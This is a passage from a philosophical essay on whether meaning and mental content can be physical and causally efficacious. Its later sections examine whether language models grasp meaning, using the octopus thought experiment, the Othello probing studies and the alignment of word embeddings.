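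On Jackson and Pettit's account, though, a belief never causes anything. We can still say that someone acted because of a belief, but the neurons cause the action. The belief programs for it, which means only that the belief is useful in explaining it. The meaning of a soprano's words would pass their test too if it happened to guarantee a high enough note. The account may also apply more narrowly than they hoped. Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that it works for higher-level properties but overlooks how these differ from higher-order ones. Philosophers usually call a property higher-order if having it consists in having some other property that meets a condition, such as playing a certain role. If meaning is a functional role, it seems to be higher-order.

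Defining meaning by functional role creates a further problem. If a state means "and" because it causes certain inferences, then "she drew the inference because her thought meant 'and'" comes close to saying that something that causes the inference caused it. Davidson noticed that such statements can still be true, just as it is true that the cause of the fire caused the fire. But the cause should then have another description that doesn't mention the effect, most likely a description of her neurons.

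### Causes of the right size

Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include enough to bring the effect about and no more. He imagines Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, who pecks at a scarlet triangle. She pecks because the triangle is red. Its being scarlet is more than was needed, because she would also have pecked at a crimson one, and its being coloured is not enough, because she wouldn't have pecked at a green one. Redness and scarlet don't compete as causes, since being scarlet is one way of being red.

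Yablo thinks that beliefs are related to brain states as red is to scarlet. If a few of Lilian's neurons had fired slightly differently but she had still believed that the glass contained water, she would still have reached for it. An exact description of her neurons therefore includes details that didn't matter to her reaching, and the belief is the better candidate for the cause. If causes are what effects depend on, this gives mental states a real influence in the present. Someone who thinks a cause must push something or transfer energy will say that this happened only among the neurons. Eric Funkhouser doubts the comparison with colours, because scarlet and crimson differ in colour, whereas two brain states that both amount to believing that there is water in the glass don't differ in what the person believes.

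Yablo's test gives a less welcome result for Twin Earth. If Oscar's belief had been about XYZ, his arm would have moved in the same way. So the belief that the liquid is *water* is too specific to be the proportional cause of the movement, just as scarlet was. The proportional cause is whatever Oscar and his double have in common, so the part of content that depends on the environment doesn't seem to cause the movement.

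Even if mechanisms respond only to form, meaning can still explain things other than individual movements. Suppose ten friends in different cities agree to meet at a café in Vienna. They take different trains and move their legs in different ways. We can explain each movement by the neurons that caused it, but that doesn't tell us why all ten arrived at the same place. They arrived there because each had a belief about that café, and if those beliefs had been about a café in Graz, they would have arrived there instead. The relation between their thoughts and the café is the right kind of thing to explain this effect, because the effect is also a relation between people and the café. Much of what we want beliefs to explain is also a relation between people and objects.

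A materialist who sharply separates syntax from semantics can say that no neuron responds to meaning, and that what people's thoughts are about still affects where they go and what they get. This requires understanding causation as the dependence of one thing on another, but causal claims about hearts and volcanoes require that too, so it makes no exception for minds.

### What the immaterialist owes

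Someone who agrees with Ross that determinate thought is partly immaterial faces the same argument and has fewer ways to answer it. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes in 1643 how a soul that has no surface and can't touch anything could move a body. Her question is out of date in that form, because physicists no longer think that all causes work by contact. The objection that an immaterial cause would have to add energy to the brain is also weaker than people often suppose. C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a soul might only redistribute the energy already there.

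But the exclusion argument doesn't depend on contact or energy. A materialist can reply that a belief and its neurons don't compete as causes, any more than Gus and his foot do, because the physical facts fix the belief. Ross can't say this, because he thinks the physical facts don't settle whether Hilda is adding. So unless completeness is false, either the immaterial part of her thought is as causally inert as the meaning of the soprano's words, or the movement of her hand has two independent sufficient causes every time she does a sum.

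Emergentists deny that physics is complete, and several writers have looked for gaps in chemistry or quantum physics that the mind might fill, but nobody has found a neuron that fires without a physical cause whenever its owner is thinking. Eugene Mills defends the view that a movement can have both a mental and a physical cause. His view requires that the movement would still have happened if the mental cause had been present without the physical one. The effects of brain damage count against this, since after a stroke some people can still understand a sum and pick out its answer but cannot write it down.

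## Views on which meaning depends on interpretation or is not real

A materialist who can't say which physical facts give a thought its meaning may doubt claim 1, that some words or thoughts mean one thing rather than another as a matter of fact. Few philosophers reject this claim outright. More weaken it by holding that people have beliefs with contents, but that the contents depend on how best to interpret those people, and that two interpretations are sometimes equally good.

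### The best interpretation of a person

According to *interpretationism*, to believe that it is raining is to be someone whom a well-informed interpreter would best make sense of by ascribing that belief. Lewis's theory of meaning is one version, since it assigns the contents that make a person's behaviour and attitudes most reasonable. Davidson imagined an interpreter who, like Quine's linguist, starts with an unknown language and no dictionary. This interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, and can do so only by assuming that they are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. If people say a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it's raining, because otherwise they would constantly be wrong.

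Dennett's version relies on prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, or by assuming that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take what he calls the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) points out that anyone can predict from this stance that a person will duck when a brick comes flying, but nobody could do it by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles. For Dennett, having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in ways we can reliably and richly predict from the intentional stance.

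An interpreter's evidence includes a person's surroundings and what the person would do in other circumstances. These facts are physical but not syntactic in the narrow sense. So interpretationists also drop claim 3, that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are syntactic. They may not need to drop claim 1, depending on how often the best interpretations disagree.

### A coin machine in Panama

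Dennett (1988) argues in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that interpretations of people can disagree for the same reason that interpretations of vending machines can. A soft-drink machine built in the United States enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa was for many years the same size and weight as a quarter. The machine works exactly as before, but different coins now count as mistakes.

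| What someone inserts | Does the machine go into state Q? | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| a US quarter | yes | correct | a mistake |
| a Panamanian quarter-balboa | yes | a mistake | correct |
| a worthless disc of the right size and weight | yes | a mistake | a mistake |

Dennett thinks that the meaning of the machine's state on its first day in Panama depends on how the machine got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the state means that a quarter-balboa is present. If the machine arrived by accident, the state means nothing yet. Fodor, Searle and Dretske can accept all this, because they think a machine has only the intentionality that people give it.

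They disagree when Dennett says the same about people. Suppose we took a man called Jones to a planet of "schmorses", which only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. When he first sees one, does he wrongly think that it's a horse, or rightly think that it's a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality, the aboutness a thing has in its own right, expect a fact about Jones to settle this. Dennett thinks we can only ask which description is more useful, as we do with the machine.

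He supports this with a story in which you want to live until 2401, so you build a robot to carry your sleeping body safely until then. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, make alliances and set its own goals. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, so does this robot, however clever it is. But natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes, so Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived too.

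One objection is that genes have no thoughts from which ours could borrow their meaning. Dennett agrees that nothing in natural selection represents anything, but replies that selection can still favour a design for one reason and not another, as it favoured hearts for pumping and not for their sound. This is a good answer, but it makes "derived" misleading. If the chain ends in a process that has no thoughts, our thoughts haven't borrowed their meaning from anyone, and a supporter of Millikan's biological theory could call that meaning original and say that selection explains it. The real disagreement is about whether selection, or anything else, always settles what a thought means.

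Dennett's clearest example of a word without a fully determinate meaning is "glug", which a tribe uses for the explosive gas in their marshes. That gas is always methane. Acetylene is also a hydrocarbon, and nothing the tribe has done or would do shows whether "glug" means methane or any hydrocarbon gas, so nothing shows whether they would be wrong to call acetylene "glug". Dennett says there is nothing more to find out. But "glug" is only imprecise, and it still definitely means some sort of gas and not a kind of tree, which is enough for claim 1.

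Dennett thinks a second drawback of his view is that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean. Kripke finds it "bizarre" to suppose that people know only indirectly that they mean plus. The drawback may be smaller than it looks. As Burge has argued, when Jones says "I'm thinking about a horse", his word "horse" gets its meaning from the same surroundings as his thought, so the two always match. He knows what he is thinking, although he can't tell which of two animals it is about without learning some biology.

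### Real patterns

Dennett denies that beliefs are convenient fictions, even if they depend on what an interpreter finds useful. He compares them to centres of gravity, which physicists rightly take seriously although they are not lumps of matter. He contrasts these with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

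Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real comes from the mathematics of information. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and in each row ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, then ten white, and so on" takes fewer, even with a list of exceptions if a few dots are wrong. With more errors, the list grows until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot version. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them dot by dot, even if nobody ever finds it.

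Beliefs pass this test easily. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. A large enough arrangement, of perhaps 10¹³ squares, could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who knew this could often predict its future by asking what a good player would do next, without calculating the state of trillions of squares. Predicting what people will do from their beliefs saves at least as much effort. By contrast, as Dennett remarks, nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see in events.

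Dennett also uses the idea to answer the worry that meaning causes nothing. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its colour and lettering matter much less than what passers-by take it to mean. He thinks that finding such a reliable pattern is finding a cause, a view much like Yablo's.

The test helps with some of the older puzzles. It excludes the program in Putnam's rock, because the list that matches the rock's states to the program's does not shorten the description. Addition is also a shorter description of someone's sums than quaddition. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a sign for quaddition and none for addition, quaddition would be simpler. With enough data the choice of language usually matters little, but it can matter a great deal when two hypotheses differ by a single clause.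 Dennett therefore needs something like Lewis's natural properties to exclude quaddition, or has to accept that it cannot be excluded.

Two patterns can also be real in the same data. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a good interpretation of a woman called Ella, and both predict her behaviour far better than chance. They agree about most things, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Even if she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he had allowed for, just as Brown does when she orders steak instead of the lobster he predicted. Davidson thought rival interpretations were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can make different predictions and still be equally good, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

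This is hard to accept, because whether Ella intends to die isn't a matter of taste. Dennett admits that in her last moments the evidence would favour Brown, but says it comes from details that both interpreters had chosen to ignore. Someone could reply that these details are physical facts about Ella, and that a complete interpretation ought to fit them. If so, many ties between interpretations would disappear. Dennett has only given reason to think that some could remain.

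Dennett used to call his view instrumentalism but later described the label as "a tactical error", as Stich notes in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*. Philosophers still argue about the label. Tadeusz Zawidzki has recently defended the reality of belief against Krzysztof Posłajko's book *Unreal Beliefs*, partly by using Dennett's ideas.

### Who interprets the interpreter?

Interpretationists seem to explain meaning in terms of something that already has meaning. To ascribe a belief to Ella, Brown must have thoughts about Ella. If Brown's thoughts have content only because a third person interprets Brown, that person needs an interpreter too, and so on without end.

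This objection refutes anyone who thinks that thoughts get their content from actual acts of interpretation. But Lewis, Davidson and Dennett don't need to say that. We can describe a mountain's height as what a careful surveyor would find, and the mountain has that height even if no surveyor ever visits. Similarly, the "ideal interpreter" is a way of describing which assignment of contents fits a person best. An assignment fits or fails to fit whether or not anyone interprets the person, so the regress doesn't start.

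A weaker version of the objection still holds. A good interpretation should represent people as reasonable and mostly right, and "reasonable" and "right" are already terms for describing beliefs. So interpretationists don't give Field the purely physical explanation he asked for. Davidson accepted this because he thought that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. His view still satisfies supervenience if physically identical worlds always have the same best interpretations.

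### Content as a gloss

Egan gives content still less weight, treating it as only a gloss that connects the scientific theory of the mind with what we wanted to know. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, an early stage of the visual system takes in the light intensity at each point of the image and computes a mathematical function that shows where the intensity changes sharply. In our world sharp changes usually occur at the edges of objects, so we say that this stage detects edges. For Egan, the theory itself specifies the function and the mechanism that computes it, while the gloss about edges explains why computing this function helps an animal to see. If the same mechanism existed where most sharp changes came from shadows, it would compute the same function, but the gloss would mention shadows.

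This makes the long dispute over what the frog's signal means less pressing. A researcher who studies how frogs feed can say it means food, and one who studies their eyes can say it means something small and dark, and neither is wrong.

Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that content pragmatism is a real alternative to dualism, eliminativism and naturalism (the view that content is real and depends on facts that don't involve content). She thinks that, when pressed, it threatens to turn into one of them. We can press it by asking whether the frog's signal would be about anything if nobody had ever studied frogs. If it would, some natural fact must make it so, and if it wouldn't, frogs don't really represent anything.

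Egan can accept the second answer for frogs and for early vision, though this means rejecting a little of what psychologists seem to say. It would be much harder to accept for every thought. Scientists write glosses to explain things to one another, so their thoughts need content that isn't a gloss. Otherwise, the regress that interpretationists can avoid would be a serious problem, because a gloss, unlike a best interpretation, exists only if someone supplies it.

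### Quine and Churchland

Quine extended his doubts about meaning to every thought. He saw a choice between physicalism and taking talk of beliefs seriously, and he kept physicalism. He held that a description of the ultimate structure of reality should mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms. He still talked about beliefs in daily life, but he thought of such talk as a kind of acting, in which we imagine ourselves in another person's position and say what we would say there.

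Quine therefore denies that there is any fact about whether two people share a belief or two sentences share a meaning, beyond what speakers' dispositions to speak settle. He still accepts truth. For him, calling "Snow is white" true is just saying that snow is white, and he takes the words of his own language at face value, so logic and physics can continue as before.

Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and probably a false one. He expects neuroscience to replace it and scientists to stop talking about beliefs altogether. Astronomy replaced Ptolemy's theory in the same way. His followers placed the planets on circles that turned upon other circles, and kept this theory for over a thousand years because they had no alternative, but the circles turned out not to exist. Churchland is therefore an eliminativist about beliefs. The Stanford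 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* entry explains that an eliminativist about some kind of thing denies that it exists, so materialists are already eliminativists about souls. Churchland still thinks that brains represent the world in some other way.

Dennett replies that Churchland is relying on a hunch. He grants that neuroscientists will predict some things that everyday psychology can't. But if their description of a person is nearly as long as a list of what each neuron does, he argues, nobody will give up talk of beliefs for it. This shows that beliefs would remain useful, which for Dennett is enough to make them real. Churchland could answer that Ptolemy's circles were also useful, though they didn't exist.

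### Thoughts about nothing

Alexander Rosenberg goes furthest, holding that no thought or sentence, including his own, is about anything. As van Woudenberg (2020) reports in *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*, Rosenberg describes the French diplomat Talleyrand's act of speaking as a series of neurons firing until his throat, tongue and lips move. In Rosenberg's view, there is no further fact about what Talleyrand had in mind.

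In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) bases his case on research on how rats navigate. Some cells in and near a rat's hippocampus fire according to its location, the direction it is facing and its speed. Neuroscientists can tell from these cells where the rat is, and predict which path it will choose without knowing its past. Rosenberg says the cells do everything a belief about location should do, using only the order and strength of their firing. Since our neurons are of the same kinds and work in much the same way, he infers that we have no beliefs either.

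The experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. Scientists can find the rat by looking at the cells because the cells' firing depends on where the rat is. Shea, among others, thinks that representation consists in such a relation when an animal uses it to get what it needs. Rosenberg answers that Shea has set aside features that beliefs are supposed to have, such as consciousness and a structure like that of sentences. Single cells may well lack these, but it doesn't follow that people do. Rosenberg even concedes that biological theories of content "did come close" to succeeding, which may be good enough for someone who expects meanings to be slightly imprecise.

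He also has to explain why we seem to know that our thoughts are about things. His example is the string "dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which sounds like nonsense until we learn that "dog" can be a verb meaning "to follow". It then means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think our experience changes at that point because meaning has been added to it, while Rosenberg says that only the mental images have changed. But we can understand the sentence without picturing anything, and two people with quite different images can agree about what would make it true. Rosenberg therefore gives up much more self-knowledge than Dennett does, since he holds that Jones isn't thinking about any animal, not just that Jones may be unable to say which one.

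### Whether the denial refutes itself

A crude objection to eliminativism is that it is self-defeating. If there are no beliefs, eliminativists don't believe that there are none, and if no sentence means anything, neither does "no sentence means anything". Rosenberg had called this objection "puerile", but Feser (2009) presses a version of it in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, and complains that eliminativists never say what accepting a theory is if it isn't having a belief.

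Churchland answered the charge that eliminativism is incoherent with a parody. A vitalist might say that anyone who denies that living things need a vital spirit must be dead, and so can't be asserting anything. This begs the question, because those who deny vital spirit also deny that being alive requires it. Similarly, eliminativists deny that asserting something requires a belief. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, finds the same fault in every argument that eliminativism must be incoherent. But the parody works better for beliefs than for meaning. Perhaps some other brain state could lead people to make assertions, but it's hard to see how an assertion could have no content.

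Paul Boghossian used this in his 1990 paper *The Status of Content* to argue that denying content is incoherent, not merely awkward to state. Rosenberg and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Content and Justification* both describe parts of his argument.

1. The best arguments against the content of thoughts apply just as well to sentences, because they concern content and not minds. Whoever accepts them must deny that sentences have content too.
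2. To have content, in the relevant sense, is to have a truth condition, a way the world must be for the sentence to be true.
3. Someone who denies that there are facts about content can say that all ascriptions of truth conditions are false. But a sentence is false only if it has a truth condition that the world doesn't meet. So this implies that some sentences have truth conditions.
4. Alternatively, they can say that such ascriptions don't state facts, and so are neither true nor false, as some philosophers say of "That joke is funny". This makes sense only if truth is a real property for which some meaningful statements aren't even eligible. On a *deflationary* view of truth like Quine's, every meaningful statement is eligible, because calling it true just repeats it.
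5. But whether a sentence is true depends on its truth condition. If there are no facts about truth conditions, truth can't be a real property.
6. So the person in step 4 needs truth to be a real property and also has to deny that it is one.

This argument is much better than the crude one because it doesn't assume that eliminativists have beliefs. It is strongest against a compromise that Wright (1993) describes in *Eliminative Materialism*, under which talk of meaning states no facts but is useful in some other way, as in the solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein. *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be?* (Wright 2002) gives reasons to doubt that any view denying the reality of ordinary psychology is both stable and reasonable to hold.

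Devitt replies that eliminativists needn't describe their view in terms of truth. Someone who denies that there are ghosts is talking about the world, not about the sentence "There are ghosts", and an eliminativist can likewise just say that nothing has content, even if this implies that sentences about content aren't true in any rich sense. *Trascendentalismo, contenido semántico y verdad* similarly argues that one can consistently call sentences true while denying that they have contents. This probably saves eliminativism from formal contradiction, but it doesn't explain how a sentence without content can deny anything.

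Rosenberg replies that nobody understands truth well enough to base an objection on it. Philosophers have failed for a century to solve the paradox of the person who says "I am lying", and he thinks that "true" may not name any real property. But he doesn't want to accept the deflationary view of truth, because he needs to say that neuroscience is better than everyday psychology in some way that goes beyond our approving of it. So he proposes that successful scientific theories share some unknown property, which he calls being "eurt" ("true" backwards), and that weak theories which never improve are "eslaf" ("false" backwards). Scientists can look for these properties as they look for any others.

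This proposal has the same difficulty as the denial itself. A theory is successful if what it predicts happens, and a string of marks predicts nothing unless it means that something will happen. Rosenberg could say instead that a theory is eurt if people who produce its sentences tend to make bridges that stand and drugs that cure. That avoids appealing to meaning, but it makes eliminativism hard to recommend. We could no longer say that the experiments on rats *support* it, since evidence supports a theory by making the theory likely to be true. We also couldn't say that its arguments are valid, since valid arguments preserve truth.

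Ross and Feser use similar points against any materialist who denies that thought is determinate. They are right about Rosenberg, who has to do without truth, reasoning and most self-knowledge until someone finds replacements for them. Quine can keep truth and logic, and Dennett can keep these along with most of what people say about their own minds. But Dennett has to deny that there is a fact about whether the tribe's word means methane.

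## Language models as a test of the distinction

Searle had to imagine his rule book because nobody in 1980 could write one that answered questions like a native speaker. Language models are the closest thing to it that anyone has built since. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. A model trained only on text is exposed to the forms of billions of sentences but never to the things they describe. Such a model therefore looks like a real test of claim 4, that syntactic facts never fix meaning.

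### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that such a model can't learn meaning is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is brilliant at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus sends back the kind of praise B used to send, and A may not notice anything wrong. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

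Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and the communicative intents people use them to express, which concern something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment encounters only the forms, so they conclude that no amount of text would teach it the relation. Searle assumed that his room would answer perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller made the riskier claim that a system trained only on form would eventually give answers that revealed its lack of understanding.

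They tried their examples on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. One of GPT-2's suggestions for dealing with the bear was to punch it and run to the store. When they asked the model five times to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that this sum was beyond any model trained purely on text.

That prediction failed within the year. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020, also learned only from text. Given some worked examples in its prompt, it got nearly all two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones. Later models give sensible advice about bears and write working programs, though most have learned from more than text, including people's ratings of their answers.

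Bender and Koller reasoned that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that a model too small to store its training text has to find some other way of predicting it. The text also contains more than Bender and Koller allowed for. They admit that the Java programs on the internet include unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial access to what the programs do. Ordinary English text likewise contains many worked sums.

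The failed prediction doesn't refute their thesis about meaning, since a model might answer every question without standing in the right relation to anyone's intents. They discussed a similar possibility for translation, writing that if models learned to translate accurately without any paired texts, this would seem either to contradict their conclusion or to show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But anyone who always concludes that the task doesn't require understanding shares Searle's position that good answers are never evidence of meaning, and needs some other argument for the thesis.

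### Roles and histories

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus story assumes that meaning depends on reference. They think meaning comes mostly from functional role. A postage stamp, for example, could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or be a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. We can recognise each of these as a stamp, without having considered it in advance, because of how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. People's concepts have these relations and shape what they write, so a model might recover the relations from text, much as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

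On their view, reference is one optional part of a word's role. People who didn't know that water is H₂O still meant something by "water", and the octopus likewise has part of the meaning of "coconut". This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the octopus has no meaning at all, but it doesn't explain why the part it has is about coconuts. Newman raised this difficulty for any theory based on structure.

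*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) argues that a model receives more than bare forms. If some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they haven't said anything. But suppose that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. He knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a short article that wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. Luke's message is false, but it is about Peano, because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model that learned from the same article got the name from the same people.

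This is Kripke's causal account of names applied to machines. It is consistent with claim 4, since the ants and Luke produce the same form, but not with claim 3, that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are syntactic. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model refers depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses the word, and they don't claim to have proved that models refer. They suggest that we would accept Izzy as a member. Izzy is an imaginary person who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. But he is human, and that may be part of why we would accept him.

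*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a causal theory of names doesn't by itself imply that models refer. Kripke required people who pick up a name to intend to use it for whatever the previous speakers used it for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention can be very slight, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference, but they leave open whether a model can have such an intention. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the appeal to history may explain how a model's words connect with earlier human uses, but it doesn't fully describe reference.

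### Copies and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend bibliotechnism, the view that the words a language model produces have meaning only by deriving it from existing text. Photocopies get their meaning in the same way. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy is still about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no intentions.

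The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address it by considering simpler programs. One picks single words at random from human texts. By a fluke it might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and each word would refer as a photocopied word does, but they think the string as a whole would mean nothing. Another program takes a human sentence and swaps the names in it. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is new, false and meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. Language models reliably preserve intelligibility, which is richer than grammar. They write intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and would presumably write gibberish if they had learned from gibberish. So a model's new sentences can have meaning without the model having any thoughts.

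Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet defending the third estate, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction, which sounds like Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the model can't have copied the name's reference from anyone. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such cases are some evidence that models have intentions, at least for anyone who takes interpretationism like Dennett's seriously.

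A bibliotechnist could say that the name gets its reference from the user, who asked for a name for a real person. Lederman and Mahowald answer that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to generate the same request. That judgement is hard to trust, because on their own account a request would mean nothing if a program had assembled it from random words. The bibliotechnist can also say that the name refers to whoever fits the surrounding description, and that the words of the description are copies. Neither reply shows that models lack intentions, but they make the new names weaker evidence that models have them.

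### Rewarding accuracy

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) look for the source of reference in how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and its predictions are checked only against text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank answers by standards such as truthfulness and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. An answer can now fail because it doesn't match the world. On a teleological theory, the model has acquired the function of stating facts, so it can misrepresent them.

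They don't think cameras would do the same job. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have far richer data than text, but it would still be predicting one part of a record from another.

The weak point is that training does not settle which function the model's answers have. The people who rank the answers can reward only what seems true to them, so the training fits both stating facts and stating what raters will accept, just as the frog's signal fits both food and small dark things. A defender needs a reason to choose the first function. The best one available is probably Millikan's kind of answer, that the raters' approval was useful because it usually went to true answers.

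Søgaard objects that two identical models could then differ in meaning. Suppose a model is so good that the feedback changes none of its internal settings. The models before and after training are identical, as are all their copies, yet only some of them refer to anything. Søgaard finds this absurd, but it is no stranger than the cases of Swampman and the perfect counterfeit banknote, which materialists who appeal to history already accept. Natural selection can also give an organ a function by preserving it unchanged, so feedback that confirms a model's settings might give them a function too.

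### Inference, reference and Searle's third axiom

Søgaard himself thinks that models have both *inferential* semantics (relations among pieces of text) and *referential* semantics (what words are about). He argues that a model must have inferential semantics because it can infer that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle, even in cases it hasn't memorised. He suspects that people who call this "all syntax" are using a different word for much the same thing, which is Rapaport's point in reverse.

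He thinks that reference depends on both history and internal structure. Suppose two models learn from the same text, including the sentence "Benny slams the door", and both correctly predict "door". One relies on the word "slams" and the other on the name "Benny". The words have the same history in both models, but the first seems to understand "door" better. This shows that history isn't enough for *understanding*, but "door" may still refer to the same thing in both models, since a confused person can still refer to doors.

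Choi (2026) claims in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* to refute Searle's third axiom, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, in any domain where we can specify which answers are correct. The argument starts from Searle's rule book. People can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, so no finite book could list all the answers, and the book must contain a method for working them out. The book could not store a reply to every ordinary conversation either. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

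Choi says that a system *knows* a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs it can produce grows without limit. On this account, meaning over a domain is the choice and ordering of operations that gives correct outputs. This usefully distinguishes a method from a list. But whether an output is correct depends on the domain, and Choi notes that 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems. He replies to Kripke and Putnam that their ambiguities disappear once someone specifies the domain, and adds that neither the arrangement nor the domain constitutes meaning alone. Searle could agree with that. If the same operations can be correct for one domain and wrong for another, syntax isn't sufficient, and something else has to settle which domain is relevant.

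Others think that no result about performance or training could show that a model means anything. *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* (Masi, 2026) argues that intrinsic meaning plausibly requires consciousness, so better sensors and feedback would improve only a model's competence. People who accept this won't be persuaded by experiments on what happens inside models. For everyone else, the experiments show what a network can get from form, which earlier philosophers could only guess at.

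### A model that saw only Othello moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games, which a computer program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was written as a list of squares in the order of play. They gave the model no rules and no picture of a board.

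After training, about 0.01% of the model's predicted moves were illegal, compared with 93% before training. To check that the model hadn't memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, trained another copy without any games that began with it, and tested the copy on those games. It still made almost no illegal predictions.

They then looked for the board inside the network. They trained a *probe*, a second, smaller network, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, against 26% when it read an untrained network. Because a probe might pick up information that the model never uses, the researchers also altered the activity until the probe's output for a chosen square changed. If the model used this internal board, its next predictions should match the legal moves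 in the altered position. On average, the predictions differed from those legal moves by 2.7 moves without the alteration and by about 0.1 with it. The alteration worked even for positions that can't occur in a real game.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the Othello model's own code was simpler than the probe suggested. It marked squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This bears on whether physical things have a syntax of their own. The researchers had started with the wrong labels, and the model's mechanism gave them a reason to prefer others, as Chalmers would expect and Searle would not.

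The experiment is strong evidence that a network can recover from form alone the structure that generated the form, but much weaker evidence about reference. The list of moves determines the position, so the position is as formal as the list. We could play the same game with 64 people who change hats, and the lists would be identical. Nothing in the model makes it about discs rather than hats, and since a program generated the training games, there were no discs in its history either. As with the pq-system, form determined the structure but not what the structure was about. That supports claim 4 without undermining materialism, because the facts that would settle this could be physical, such as somebody connecting the model to a real board.

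### Matching two models without a dictionary

Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Words used in similar ways lie close together. In 2017 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues took one such space for English and another for Spanish, made from separate texts, and tried to line them up without a dictionary or any translated sentences. They rotated the English points until a network trained to tell the two sets apart no longer could, and then refined the fit. For about four in five English test words, the nearest Spanish point was a correct translation. For English and Chinese, the figure was only about a third.

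Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did the same for whole passages and for models with different designs and training data. They trained a converter to turn one model's points into points that looked like the other's, and to recover the originals when converting back. They then compared each converted point with the one the second model assigned to the same passage. The similarity was as high as 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

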